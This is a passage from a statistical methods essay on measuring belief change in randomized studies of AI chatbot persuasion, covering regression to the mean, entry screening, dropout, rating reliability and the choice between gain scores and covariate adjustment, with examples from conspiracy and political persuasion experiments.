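Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, randomly assigned participants to have an AI argue for or against a conspiracy theory, but had no untreated control group. They included only people who were unsure about the theory, meaning those who rated it between 25 and 75. In the first of four experiments, with 1,092 participants and an average initial rating of 55, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against.

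The comparison between the arms is sound because any regression to the mean should have affected both equally. The side the AI took therefore made a difference of about 25.7 points. The study also uses this comparison to analyze which people were most persuadable, for the stated reason that there was no arm without persuasion.

The change within each arm is less certain. Costello and colleagues say they omitted a no-conversation arm because earlier work found "essentially no belief change" among people who discussed an unrelated topic. But the earlier controls were firm believers, with averages above 80, admitted by a single threshold at 50. The new participants were doubtful, had to score within a window, and came from a different recruitment marketplace. These differences matter because regression to the mean depends on who was excluded. Suppose the window mostly removed people above 75,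 and the average before screening was 65. At a reliability of 0.8, the admitted group's average would drift up from 55 to 57 without any conversation. The AI's true effects would then be a rise of 11.6 points and a fall of 14.1.

A drift of 2 points hardly affects the claim that AI can strengthen conspiracy beliefs, but it matters a good deal to the claim that AI is about as good at promoting them as at debunking them. In the study, the estimated difference between the two effects is 1.5 points (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 4.0), and every point of drift changes that difference by 2 points.

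The third experiment has more room for error. When the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.6 points and lowered it by 11.0. For the two effects to be equal, untreated ratings would have had to fall by 3.2 points, which is more than they fell in either control arm in 2024.

The entry window also makes a finding about large changes harder to interpret. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Participants who start above 60 don't have room to rise by 40 points, and those who start below 40 can't fall that far. The average starting rating was 55, so more people probably started above 60 than below 40, and the limits of the scale may account for part of the gap.

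### Entry rules that imitate entrenchment

Recruiting undecided people makes sense for testing whether an AI polarizes them, but it also makes them appear to polarize. In the running example, where no belief changes, people who first answer exactly 50 are on average 10.7 points from the midpoint when they answer again. For everyone admitted with an answer from 45 to 55, the average distance rises from 2.5 points to 10.9. These people's underlying beliefs were already about 7.4 points from the midpoint on average, but the entry rule admitted only those whose error happened to bring their first answer close to 50. The second answer has a new error, which spreads the answers out again.

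The average rating stays at 50 throughout, so a researcher who looks only at averages will see nothing wrong. Signed extremity falls slightly, from 2.5 to 2.0, while folded extremity more than quadruples. With a wider entry window, from 25 to 75, folded extremity still rises, but only from 11.3 to 13.8. A randomized control arm would show the same rise, and subtracting that rise from the treatment arm's removes the artifact.

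Researchers who expect beliefs to harden may exclude the firmest believers to leave room for ratings to rise. This upper limit can make even the average rating rise through regression to the mean, which looks like entrenchment. If a population of believers averages 75, the people admitted average 65, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.8, the second ratings of those admitted will average 67 without any real change in belief.

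A study can instead have no threshold. Dollman argues that a fall from 40 to 20 is as real a reduction in belief as one from 80 to 40, and he keeps both. The drawback is that the sample then includes people with no belief to entrench, such as the 6% of DebunkBot users who answered 0 both times. A study can also admit people based on a screening rating and then ask again for the prior rating. If the errors are independent, people who score above 50 on the screening question average 67.8 on that question, 64.3 on the prior rating and 64.3 on the post rating, so the regression happens before the chat begins. Asking the questions on different days makes independence more plausible.

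### Sorting people after the chat

Sorting users by their post rating can make successful persuasion look like entrenchment, because it makes error look like hardening. Suppose a chat in the running example lowers every user's underlying belief by 5 points. The users who end at 80 had an average prior rating of 78, so they appear to have hardened by 2 points even though the chat weakened their beliefs.

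A control arm doesn't remove the bias from selecting people by their answers after the chat. If a chat lowers every belief by 10 points, people who still answer above 50 afterwards average 64.7 in the AI arm and 67.8 in the control arm. The difference is about 3 points instead of 10 because weaker believers in the AI arm fell to 50 or below and were excluded, while similar people in the control arm were kept. Random assignment makes the full arms comparable, but not the groups that remain after this selection.

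Costello and colleagues sort participants this way when they examine what people would post on social media. They report that arguing against a theory had a larger effect on posting than arguing for it, even among participants whose own belief had not moved towards the AI's position. They take this as a sign that what people post can differ from what they privately believe. But some of those participants may have changed their minds without their ratings showing it. In the running example, a chat that lowered every belief by 10 points would still leave 24% of people with a second rating at least as high as their first.

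The same study handles another kind of sorting more carefully. When instructed to be accurate, the AI argued for the theory in only 85.2% of the conversations where it was supposed to. The researchers wanted to compare persuasion only where the AI had cooperated, but dropping just the failed conversations would have removed certain theories and participants from one arm and kept similar ones in the other. They therefore estimated which conversations in the opposing arm were ones where the AI would have cooperated if asked to argue for the theory, and kept only those. Arguing for the theory still had a smaller effect than arguing against it, by 3.1 points.

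### When people leave

Participants who drop out select themselves out of the sample, which can bias the result. Suppose an agreeable chatbot moves 50 users 10 points further in the direction they leaned and another 50 users 10 points back, for an average effect of zero. If ten of the second group lose patience and leave before the post rating, the remaining 90 show an average hardening of 1.1 points. The problem may not show up in the prior ratings, because the users who left may have started out like everyone else.

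In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 5.08% of participants left during the full dialogue, 2.40% during the unrelated chat and 0.82% in the single-message arm. These differences were unlikely to be due to chance. When Costello and colleagues assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind, the dialogue's effect was still 12.5 points. They call this assumption conservative, but it would overstate the effect if the AI had annoyed the leavers into believing more strongly. Even then, the leavers could not have seriously distorted the result, because they were only 18 of the 354 people in the dialogue arm. For that arm's average fall to match the control arm's, each leaver's belief would have had to rise by about 245 points on a 100-point scale.

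Equal dropout rates are reassuring but don't guarantee that the arms remain comparable, since irritated believers could leave one arm while bored doubters leave the other. In the first of the 2024 experiments, 15.7% of the AI arm and 15.6% of the control arm were missing after ten days, and 32.1% and 31.1% after two months. Costello and colleagues found no significant difference in prior belief between people in the AI arm who returned and those who didn't. When they assumed that people missing from the follow-up had gone back to their original ratings, the estimated effect was still 12.7 points.

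## Estimating the error in belief ratings

A randomized control arm removes regression to the mean from the average effect, so a researcher can estimate it without knowing the size of the rating error. The researcher does need to know the size of the error to answer other questions, such as how much a particular user changed, what the users who changed most have in common, and how far ratings would have drifted in a study with no control arm. The running example assumes an error SD of 10 points and a reliability of 0.8, but a real study has to estimate both.

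### Where the error comes from

Some people have no settled view to report. Someone who has never thought about ranked-choice voting has to make up an answer on the spot and may give a different one ten minutes later. Others answer 50 to mean that they don't know, or leave the slider where it started, as some DebunkBot users may have done.

Rounding hides some changes in belief and exaggerates others. If a person rounds their belief to the nearest of 0, 50 and 100, a change from 60 to 70 doesn't show in their ratings, but a change from 74 to 76 shows as a jump of 50 points.

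Inattention has a larger effect. If one person in ten answers at random both times, anywhere on the scale, the correlation between the two ratings in the running example falls from 0.80 to about 0.68. The amount of inattention varies between survey panels. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports the same six political experiments on three panels, with 13,163 American participants in total. On a question about foreign aid, taking account of people's first answers reduced the unexplained spread in their second answers by 45% on Prolific but by only 30% on Lucid, where participants failed far more attention checks. Those reductions imply correlations between the two answers of roughly 0.84 and 0.71, after allowing for party and ideology. A reliability figure borrowed from another panel may therefore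 be quite inaccurate.

Attention might also fade during a survey, which would make the post rating noisier than the prior rating. *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026) found that an item's position had little effect in five surveys with 15,159 participants. A tiring conversation with a chatbot could still make the post rating noisier, even if a few more survey questions do not.

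Question wording can change ratings substantially. In Jordan and colleagues' samples, support for spending on "assistance to the poor" was about 17 to 20 points higher on a 0–100 scale than support for spending on "welfare". Under the standard model, the effect of wording is part of the underlying belief if both ratings use the same wording, but it becomes a source of error if the wording changes between ratings.

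An AI's paraphrase of a participant's belief can also introduce error. Suppose a participant thinks the government knew about an attack in advance, but the AI's summary says the government planned it. If the participant rates that summary twice, the mistake won't make the ratings less consistent, but both will be about a claim the participant never made. If the AI writes a new summary before the second rating, any difference between the summaries adds to the rating error. Researchers can reduce both problems by letting participants correct the summary and then using the same version for both ratings.

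Some unexplained changes in ratings are real changes in belief. Someone who reads an alarming article and moves from 60 to 70 has changed their mind, even if the effect is gone by next week. A second rating shows only that the answer moved, so separating real change from error requires more data or an assumption about how quickly beliefs change.

### Estimating reliability from repeated answers

The correlation between the two ratings equals their reliability if nobody's belief changes, the errors are independent, and the ratings have equal variances. Each method in the table uses a different source for the second measurement.

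| Second measurement | Estimate of reliability | Main assumptions | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control arm's post rating | Correlation with the prior rating | No real change; independent errors of equal size | Too high if people remember; too low if beliefs change |
| The same question, or a reworded one, asked again before the chat | Correlation between the two answers | Both versions measure the same belief; independent errors of equal size | Too high if people remember; too low if the new wording changes the meaning |
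| Several questions about one belief | *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*), for the average of *k* questions that correlate with each other at *r* on average | All questions measure the belief equally well; unrelated errors | Too high if a passing mood affects every answer; too low if the questions cover different beliefs |
| A rating from an earlier session | Correlation with the prior rating | No real change between sessions; independent errors of equal size | Too low if beliefs change |

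Four questions with an average correlation of 0.5 have a combined reliability of 0.8 under the Spearman-Brown formula. Asking one question twice and averaging the answers likewise raises the reliability in the running example from 0.8 to 0.89, provided the errors in the two answers are independent.

The control arm also gives the error in scale points. If beliefs stay the same, the SD of the differences between the two ratings, divided by √2, is the error SD. In the running example this is 14.1 ÷ 1.41 = 10.

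Screening participants by their prior rating distorts the correlation between their prior and post ratings. In the running example, the correlation is only 0.63 among people who first answer above 50, because screening has removed half of the range of prior ratings. The slope for predicting the post rating from the prior rating is still 0.8, so a researcher with a screened sample should report the slope instead.

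Small control arms give imprecise estimates. With 100 people and an observed correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. In the running example, the expected fall for someone who first answers 80 could then be between 4 and 8.5 points.

### Memory and the retest interval

If memory makes the errors in the running example correlate at 0.5, their covariance is 50, and the correlation between the ratings is (400 + 50) ÷ 500 = 0.9. A researcher who treats 0.9 as the reliability will estimate the error SD as 7.1 points instead of 10.

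A correlation of 0.9 is still the right figure for predicting how far ratings will regress, as long as participants in the control arm waited as long between ratings as those in the AI arm and remembered their answers about as well. Remembering earlier answers raises the correlation, but it also reduces the regression. The figure is too high only for estimating how close a single rating is to the person's underlying belief.

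People don't always remember their own answers. Jordan and colleagues asked participants in three of the experiments whether their view had changed since earlier in the survey. About 30% of the answers had changed, and in half of those cases the participant reported no change. Some had presumably forgotten their first answer. Others may have been right that their view was the same, even though their rating had changed.

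A longer interval between ratings reduces the influence of memory but leaves more time for real change. Suppose 300 of the 400 units of belief variance in the running example reflect lasting views, and the other 100 reflect moods and news that affect a person for a day. Two ratings on the same day then correlate at 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8, while two ratings a month apart correlate at 300 ÷ 500 = 0.6. People who first answer 80 will average 74 later that day and 68 a month later. A study with a one-month follow-up therefore needs a one-month retest, since a same-day retest would account for only six points of the 12-point fall.

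Three sessions can separate error from lasting change. If the ratings are equally reliable each time and their errors are independent, then

reliability = (correlation of 1 and 2 × correlation of 2 and 3) ÷ correlation of 1 and 3

With correlations of 0.72 between neighbouring sessions and 0.648 between the first and third, the reliability is 0.8. The rest of the drop in correlation comes from real changes in belief. The formula also assumes that the first belief affects the third only through the second, so it fails if people drift away from a view and then return to it.

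Retest data also matter for claims that a discussion has reshuffled opinions. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) measures this reshuffling with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of people's opinions before and after deliberation and equals 1 if the order stays the same. In the running example, error alone lowers the correlation to 0.59 even when no belief has changed. A value of 0.59 after a discussion would be evidence of reshuffling only if the correlation were higher among people who answered the survey twice without a discussion.

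### Two good ratings can make a poor difference

The gain score is the post rating minus the prior rating. Subtraction removes much of what the two ratings share, which is mostly belief, and keeps the error from both. Suppose both ratings have variance *V* and the same reliability, with independent errors. Then

variance of gain scores = 2*V* × (1 − pre/post correlation)

error variance in gain scores = 2*V* × (1 − reliability)

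The reliability of the gain score is the share of its variance that isn't error:

gain-score reliability = (reliability − pre/post correlation) ÷ (1 − pre/post correlation)

In the running example, suppose an AI chat moves some people up and others down, so that the pre/post correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.7 while the spread of ratings stays the same. The gain-score reliability is (0.8 − 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 0.33. The gain scores have a variance of 300, of which 200 is error. The other 100 is variance in people's true changes, which therefore have an SD of 10 points. True changes vary a lot, but a single person's gain score is a poor measure of their true change. If the average change is zero and changes are normally distributed, people whose ratings rose by 20 points truly rose by about 7 on average.

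The average effect can still be trustworthy when gain-score reliability is this low. If the chat lowered everyone's belief by exactly 10 points, the pre/post correlation would still be 0.8 and the average fall would be easy to detect, but the gain-score reliability would be zero because people's true changes would not differ. Low reliability does make it harder to explain who changed. With a gain-score reliability of 0.33, a trait that truly correlates with change at 0.5 will appear to correlate at 0.29, even if the researcher measures the trait perfectly.

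### Noise in DeliberationBench

The same weakening occurs when researchers compare average changes across topics. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested whether language models influence people in the same direction as Deliberative Polls do. They recruited 4,088 Americans, assigned each to one of 12 topics, and had them rate policy proposals on that topic from 0 to 10. Three-quarters discussed the topic with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the rest chatted about travel. Everyone then rated the proposals again. For each of the 65 proposals, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change with the change in one of four earlier polls.

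The two sets of changes were positively correlated, both for questions about American politics (p = 0.02) and for questions about AI chatbots (p = 0.01). In the travel group there was no significant association with the polls (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). Hewitt and colleagues caution that noise in both datasets weakens these correlations, which therefore probably understate the true association. The standard formula is

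observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first set × reliability of second set)

About 250 people discussed each proposal with an AI. With the running example's error, rescaled to 0–10, the average change on a proposal would have an error SD of about 0.09. If the true average changes varied across proposals with an SD of 0.15, the reliability of the average changes, as opposed to individual ratings, would be 0.74. If the poll results had a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.6 between them and the average changes would appear as 0.49. Differences in who happened to take part would weaken the observed correlation further.

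The travel group was a third as large, so its averages were noisier. Under the same assumptions, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear there as 0.40. The lack of an association in that group is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Testing directly whether the two correlations differ would be more convincing.

The two datasets came from different people, so independent errors could weaken the overall correlation but could not systematically create one. This no longer holds if researchers select people by their initial attitudes in both datasets. Supporters of a vaguely worded proposal would then regress toward the mean more than supporters of a clear one in both datasets, and the changes would correlate even without any influence. Hewitt and colleagues report that the association held within groups defined by initial attitudes, but for this reason that result is less secure than the overall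 correlation.

A control group is even more necessary for interpreting individual changes. After an AI chat, ratings of political proposals moved by an average of 0.94 points, regardless of direction. In the running example, error alone would produce an average movement of 1.13 points on the same scale. The SD of ratings also rose by 0.11 points, a possible sign of polarization, but the rise was not significantly different from the control group's (p = 0.07). An increase in the error SD of the second rating from 1.0 to about 1.2 points would be enough to produce a rise of that size.

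Even after correcting for rating error, the polls might still not be a stable benchmark. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that they have to assume people in another random sample would not have changed their minds in dramatically different ways.

### Corrections that use duplicate ratings

The simplest correction reverses the formula, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the example above, 0.49 ÷ 0.82 returns the original 0.6. The correction widens the confidence interval as it increases the estimate, so it doesn't make weak evidence stronger. If the reliability estimates are too low, it can produce a correlation above 1.

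Duplicate ratings also allow an instrumental-variable correction. Suppose participants rate a belief twice before the chat, with independent errors. Rating B then contains information about the belief but none about the error in rating A, which makes B a valid "instrument" for A. The corrected slope for predicting the post rating is

covariance of B and post rating ÷ covariance of B and A

In the running example's control arm, the corrected slope is 400 ÷ 400 = 1, while the ordinary slope on rating A is 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8. They differ because the ratings regressed toward the mean even though the underlying beliefs did not change. The same idea can be used to correct the martingale slope.

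Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv introduced a version of this method in 2019 that uses each rating as the instrument for the other and combines the two estimates, so the result doesn't depend on which rating the researcher calls A. They replicated three classic experiments and found that results changed substantially once they allowed for measurement error.

The correction is only partial if the duplicate ratings share some error. If a participant remembers rating A when giving rating B, and the errors in the two ratings correlate at 0.5, the corrected slope is 400 ÷ 450 = 0.89, assuming the error in the post rating is independent of the other two. Both duplicates also have to come before the chat, because a rating collected afterwards includes the chat's effect.

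Selecting people by one of the duplicate ratings can make the correction overshoot. Suppose a study admits only people in the running example whose rating A is above 50, and then uses B as the instrument for A. The corrected slope in the control arm is 1.35, although nobody has changed their mind. An analyst without a control arm could easily read that as entrenchment. The slope is too high because the entry rule makes the error in A depend on belief: people with beliefs below 50 got in only if their error was upward. Using B as the predictor and A as the instrument gives the correct slope of 1. A researcher who screened people by one rating should therefore not combine the two versions of the correction.

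Even a valid instrument makes estimates less precise. Dong and Millimet (2023), in *Embrace the Noise*, note that instrumental-variable estimates are also biased, although the bias disappears as samples grow, and argue that ignoring measurement error is sometimes acceptable. In a small study with a poor duplicate measure, the correction may replace a modest, predictable bias with an erratic estimate.

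Latent-variable models treat several ratings as imperfect measures of an unobserved belief and estimate the beliefs and the errors together. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) applied this idea to a large randomized experiment on deliberation. It defined persuasion as a change in the systematic part of a person's preference, separate from measurement error.

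Such a model can't estimate the error from one rating before the chat and one after without further assumptions. Those ratings give two variances and a covariance, but the model has five unknowns: the variance of beliefs before and after, their covariance, and an error variance for each rating. Two ratings on each occasion give ten variances and covariances for seven unknowns, if all the ratings use the same scale and every error is independent. But adding ratings doesn't help if the chat changes what the question means to people. A user who learns from the AI that a "conspiracy" can include ordinary price-fixing may give a higher rating without believing anything new about the world.

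### Whether asking beforehand changes the answer

Every method so far requires at least one rating before the chat, and giving that rating might affect what follows. People may try to stay consistent with their first answer, think harder about the topic, or guess what the study is testing. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs with and without repeated measurement in six studies. The results tended to be the same, and repeated measurement made them substantially more precise.

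Jordan and colleagues ran a much larger test and did find a difference. Each participant took part in all six experiments, and the researchers measured the participant's opinion twice in four of them, chosen at random. Effects were on average 20% smaller in those four (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). For samples of equal size, the standard error was typically about half as large.

Those two figures allow a rough calculation of when to ask for a rating beforehand. Suppose the AI's true effect is 5 points and a study with only post ratings would have a standard error of 2. With a prior rating, the expected estimate is 4 and the standard error is 1, so the typical total error falls from 2 points to 1.4. In a study 16 times as large, the standard error without a prior rating is only 0.5, and asking beforehand raises the typical error to about 1 point. Asking beforehand reduces the typical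 error only when the true effect is less than about 4.3 times the standard error without a prior rating. It will reduce the error in most studies of chatbots and belief, but may increase it in a very large one.

Spacing the questions further apart within a survey does not seem to help. Jordan and colleagues randomly varied the distance and found that effects became very slightly smaller as it grew. They suggest a desire for consistency as a possible cause of the overall reduction, because the reduction was 54% among people who correctly reported whether their answer had changed and only 2% among the others. But they asked about change after the treatment, which may have affected who reported correctly, and they warn against relying on this comparison.

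Asking people the same question repeatedly can also make the measured effect larger. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* describes two survey experiments in which this happened, apparently because the second question gave people a chance to revise their view. Each person saw several conditions in turn, so the result may not apply to a single rating before a single chat.

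When a study shows each person several conditions, the effect of one may carry over into the next. For example, participants might talk with both a sycophantic and a neutral chatbot, in random order, and rate the belief after each. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that combining the ratings from both chats gives the right average effect only if the carryover is equal, on average, for the two orders. If it differs by 4 points, the combined estimate is off by 2 points.

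Researchers often test for a difference in carryover and combine the periods if they find none. Liu and Zhang prove that under mild conditions this test is less powerful than the test for the treatment effect in the first period alone. To show that it can miss a difference, they took Clifford and colleagues' data and subtracted 0.20 points, on a three-point scale, from the second answers of people who had seen the conditions in one order, and the test still found no difference in carryover. They recommend arguing for equal carryover on substantive grounds and reporting how large the difference would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

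A study of average persuasion can test whether asking for a prior rating affects the results by randomly assigning some people in each arm to skip it. A study of entrenchment can't drop the prior rating for everyone, because the rating shows which way each person leaned. Researchers could collect it in a session several days earlier, but some participants might drop out before the chat. As *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out, the expected gain in precision from a prior rating assumes that the sample stays the same size. If the prior rating halves the standard error, a study would have to lose three-quarters of its participants before that gain disappeared.

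## Analysing a randomized study: gain scores or covariate adjustment

A researcher with prior ratings, post ratings and a randomized control arm still has to decide how to combine them into an estimate of the AI's average effect. The simplest method ignores the prior ratings and subtracts the control arm's average post rating from the AI arm's. A second method does the same with gain scores (each person's post rating minus their prior rating). The third, covariate adjustment, fits a line to everyone's ratings:

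post rating = constant + effect × arm + slope × prior rating + residual

The variable *arm* is 1 for people who talked with the AI and 0 for controls, so its coefficient is the estimated effect.

All three methods use the same formula with a different value of *b*:

estimated effect = difference in average post ratings − *b* × difference in average prior ratings

Comparing post ratings sets *b* to 0, and comparing gain scores sets it to 1. Covariate adjustment sets it to the slope in the data, which is about 0.8 in the running example.

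Random assignment makes the difference between the groups' average prior ratings zero in the long run, so all three methods estimate the same effect. Error in the prior ratings flattens the slope from 1 to 0.8, which makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the slope multiplies a difference that averages zero. If the groups weren't randomly assigned, they may hold different beliefs from the start, and then the choice of *b* can change the conclusion.

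To estimate entrenchment, the researcher applies the same methods to signed extremity (distance from 50 towards the person's original side). Regression to the mean lowers average signed extremity equally in both arms, so it doesn't affect the comparison under any of the three methods.

### Precision and sample size

Suppose both ratings have variance *V* and correlate at *r*. The variance of one person's post rating minus *b* times their prior rating is then

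*V* × (1 − 2*br* + *b*²)

With *b* = 0 this is *V*, and with *b* = 1 it is 2*V*(1 − *r*). It is smallest when *b* = *r*, where it equals *V*(1 − *r*²). Because the two ratings have equal variances, *r* is also the slope that covariate adjustment estimates. Dividing by *V* gives the variance of each estimate relative to a comparison of post ratings:

| Pre/post correlation | Post ratings only: 1 | Gain scores: 2(1 − *r*) | Covariate adjustment: 1 − *r*² |
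|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.40 | 0.91 |

When prior and final ratings correlate below 0.5, analysing gain scores gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the prior ratings, because subtracting a weakly related rating adds more error than it removes. Covariate adjustment avoids this by subtracting a smaller share of the prior rating when it is a weaker predictor of the final one.

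*Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials* gives the formula for turning these variances into numbers of participants. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, a comparison of post ratings needs

people per arm = 2 × variance × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect²

and *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials* multiplies this by 1 − *r*² for covariate adjustment. Detecting a 5-point effect in the running example takes 314 people per arm with post ratings only, 126 with gain scores and 113 with covariate adjustment. Averaging two prior ratings with independent errors would reduce the last figure to 91, and a prior rating with no error would reduce it to 63.

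A planner who varies the correlation *r* has to let the spread of the gain scores vary with it. *Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means* keeps that spread fixed in one worked example, so covariate adjustment appears to need more people than gain scores when *r* is below 0.6. With the same effect and the same spread of post ratings, covariate adjustment can't need more people in a large study, because the variance of gain scores is never less than 1 − *r*² times the variance of post ratings.

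Studies of entrenchment benefit less from prior ratings than you would expect from the table. Scoring people by the side they started on, or recruiting only people above 50, halves the range of prior ratings. In the running example, the relative variances become 1, 0.63 and 0.61, so covariate adjustment is barely better than gain scores. A chat that moves every belief 10% further from 50 raises average signed extremity by only 1.4 points, and detecting that would take about 1,450 people per arm even with covariate adjustment.

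### When the arms start apart by chance

Random assignment equalises the arms only on average. In the running example, with 100 people per arm, the arms would start at least 3 points apart in about a third of studies.

Suppose the AI arm starts 3 points higher by chance, and the chat then raises every belief by 5 points. The formula for regression to the mean applies to the gap between the arms as well as to individuals. At a reliability of 0.8, we should expect 2.4 of the 3 points to reflect a difference in underlying beliefs, which carries over to the post ratings. The other 0.6 points are error, which doesn't carry over because the second rating has new error. The post ratings should therefore differ by 5 + 2.4 = 7.4 points.

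Comparing post ratings gives an estimate of 7.4, which is too high. Gain scores subtract the full 3-point baseline difference and give 4.4, which is too low because 0.6 of those points would have disappeared anyway. Covariate adjustment subtracts 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and gives the correct 5. The adjustment is also right if participants remember their first answers, because the slope in the data rises with the carry-over.

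The other two methods are still correct on average over all possible random assignments. Lin (2013) remarks in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data* that this is hardly reassuring to a researcher whose own assignment came out lopsided. But a researcher who chooses a method after seeing the data could report 7.4, 4.4 or 5 from the same experiment. Lin considers this danger and the transparency of a simple comparison the strongest reasons to prefer unadjusted estimates. Specifying the adjustment before collecting data removes most of the danger.

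### The case for gain scores

Gain scores are easy to explain. A reader can understand "belief fell by 8 points after the AI chat and by 1 point after the control chat" without knowing about regression. But covariate adjustment also gives an effect in points on the rating scale, and a researcher can report the average change in each arm beside it.

It is even possible to keep the gain score as the outcome. Subtracting the prior rating from both sides of the covariate-adjustment equation gives

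gain score = constant + effect × arm + (slope − 1) × prior rating + residual

The estimated effect and its standard error are exactly the same as before. Only the slope changes, from 0.8 to −0.2 in the running example.

Gain scores also fix *b* at 1, so the slope doesn't have to be estimated. Under random assignment, a fixed *b* gives an exactly unbiased estimate of the treatment effect, whereas estimating *b* from the same data introduces a small bias. Lin shows that quadrupling the sample cuts this bias to about a quarter but the standard error only to about half, so the bias matters less in larger studies. He suggests that researchers who still want to avoid it take two measurements before the treatment, regress the later one on the earlier one, and use that slope as *b*. In a chatbot study, this would require asking participants about the belief twice before the chat.

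### When the two arms have different slopes

Both the precision formulas and *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* assume that the treatment has the same effect at every prior rating. That assumption would be false if an AI persuaded firm believers more than doubters. The statistician David Freedman argued in 2008 that random assignment doesn't justify such assumptions, and that covariate adjustment can make estimates less precise when the assumptions are false.

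Lin's solution is to give each arm its own slope:

post rating = constant + effect × arm + slope × centred prior + extra slope × arm × centred prior + residual

The centred prior is a person's prior rating minus the average prior rating of the whole sample. In large samples, this "interacted" regression is at least as precise as either the simple comparison of post ratings or ordinary covariate adjustment, even if the true relationship between prior and post ratings is not a straight line.

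Centring matters because the coefficient on *arm* is the effect for someone whose prior variable is zero. Suppose the slope is 0.8 in the control arm and 0.4 in the AI arm, and the chat lowers the average rating by 5 points in a sample whose average first rating is 50. With an uncentred prior, the coefficient is the effect for someone who first answered 0, which is +15. A researcher who reads it as the average effect would report that the AI strengthened the belief, when on average it weakened it.

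A single slope does little harm when the arms are the same size. Suppose the slope is 0.4 in the AI arm and 0.8 in the control arm, and the AI arm starts 3 points higher. Each arm is then 1.5 points from the overall average, and the right adjustment is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.8 points. A single slope of 0.6 also gives 1.8, because it adjusts the AI arm too much and the control arm too little by the same amount. If three-quarters of participants are in the AI arm, that arm is only 0.75 points from the overall average and the control arm is 2.25 points from it, so the right adjustment is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 2.25 = 2.1 points. A single slope gives only about 1.5, because it mostly reflects the larger arm.

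Lin simulated an extreme case with 1,000 people, in which the covariate predicted higher outcomes in one arm and lower outcomes in the other. With three-quarters of the people in the first arm, ordinary covariate adjustment raised the standard deviation of the estimates from 0.093 to 0.171, while the interacted regression reduced it to 0.081. Ordinary adjustment is unlikely to do this much harm in belief studies, since people with high prior ratings usually have higher post ratings in both arms. But many belief studies have more than two arms, and a single slope for all arms can then reduce precision even if the arms are equal in size, because data from one arm affect the comparison between two others.

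The conventional standard error formula assumes that people vary equally around the line in both arms, but an AI chat that persuades some people and not others will increase the variation in its arm. Suppose true changes in the running example have an SD of 10 points and are unrelated to prior ratings. With 100 people in the AI arm and 300 in the control arm, the conventional standard error is about 1.65 points when it should be 1.84. Robust standard errors, also called Huber–White or "sandwich" standard errors, allow for unequal variation. Lin proves that in large samples they are either correct or too large. They can be too small in small samples, so statisticians have developed corrections such as HC2.

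### Why a significant change in one arm is not an effect

Some researchers test the change in each arm separately and conclude that the AI had an effect if the AI arm changed significantly and the control arm did not. Suppose belief rises by 4 points in the AI arm and 2 points in the control arm, each with a standard error of 1.8. The first rise is significant (p = 0.03) and the second is not (p = 0.27). The difference between them is 2 points with a standard error of 2.5 (p = 0.43), which is no evidence that the AI had an effect.

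Regression to the mean makes the mistake worse, because a within-arm test can find a significant change even when nothing influenced anyone. Take the earlier example, in which everyone first answers above 50 and the AI raises beliefs by enough to cancel the regression. With 200 people in each arm, the control arm's expected fall of 3.5 points is significant (p < 0.001), while the AI arm's average doesn't change. From separate tests, a reader might conclude that the control activity moderated people's beliefs and the AI had no effect. The AI's effect is the difference between the arms, which is 3.5 points with a standard error of about 1.3.

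### The UK political persuasion experiments

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used covariate adjustment to analyse three British experiments. The experiments had 76,977 participants, but only 42,357 different people, because some took part more than once. Participants rated an issue before and after the conversation by answering three questions on a 0–100 scale. In the treatment arms, one of 19 language models argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. The control arm had no persuasive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues regressed the rating after the conversation on the arm and the prior rating, with HC2 standard errors, and say they included the prior rating to increase precision.

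GPT-4o moved attitudes by 8.4 points relative to the control arm in the first experiment (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 8.9), and a later version of the same model moved them by 11.8 points in the third (11.0 to 12.6). Intervals this narrow make it possible to detect differences that smaller studies could miss. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than a written message from it (1.5 to 4.4). *Just the Facts* found almost the same difference in its conspiracy experiments, 2.8 points, but its interval included zero.

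Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment without giving a post rating. When Hackenburg and colleagues assumed that these people had not changed their minds, GPT-4o's effect in the first experiment fell only from 8.4 to 8.1 points.

Gain scores would probably have given similar estimates in such large samples. The two methods' estimates differ by (1 − slope) × the starting gap between the arms. With 1,000 people per arm and the running example's ratings, the gap has a standard error of 1 point, so the estimates would typically differ by about 0.2 points.

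### The election dialogues

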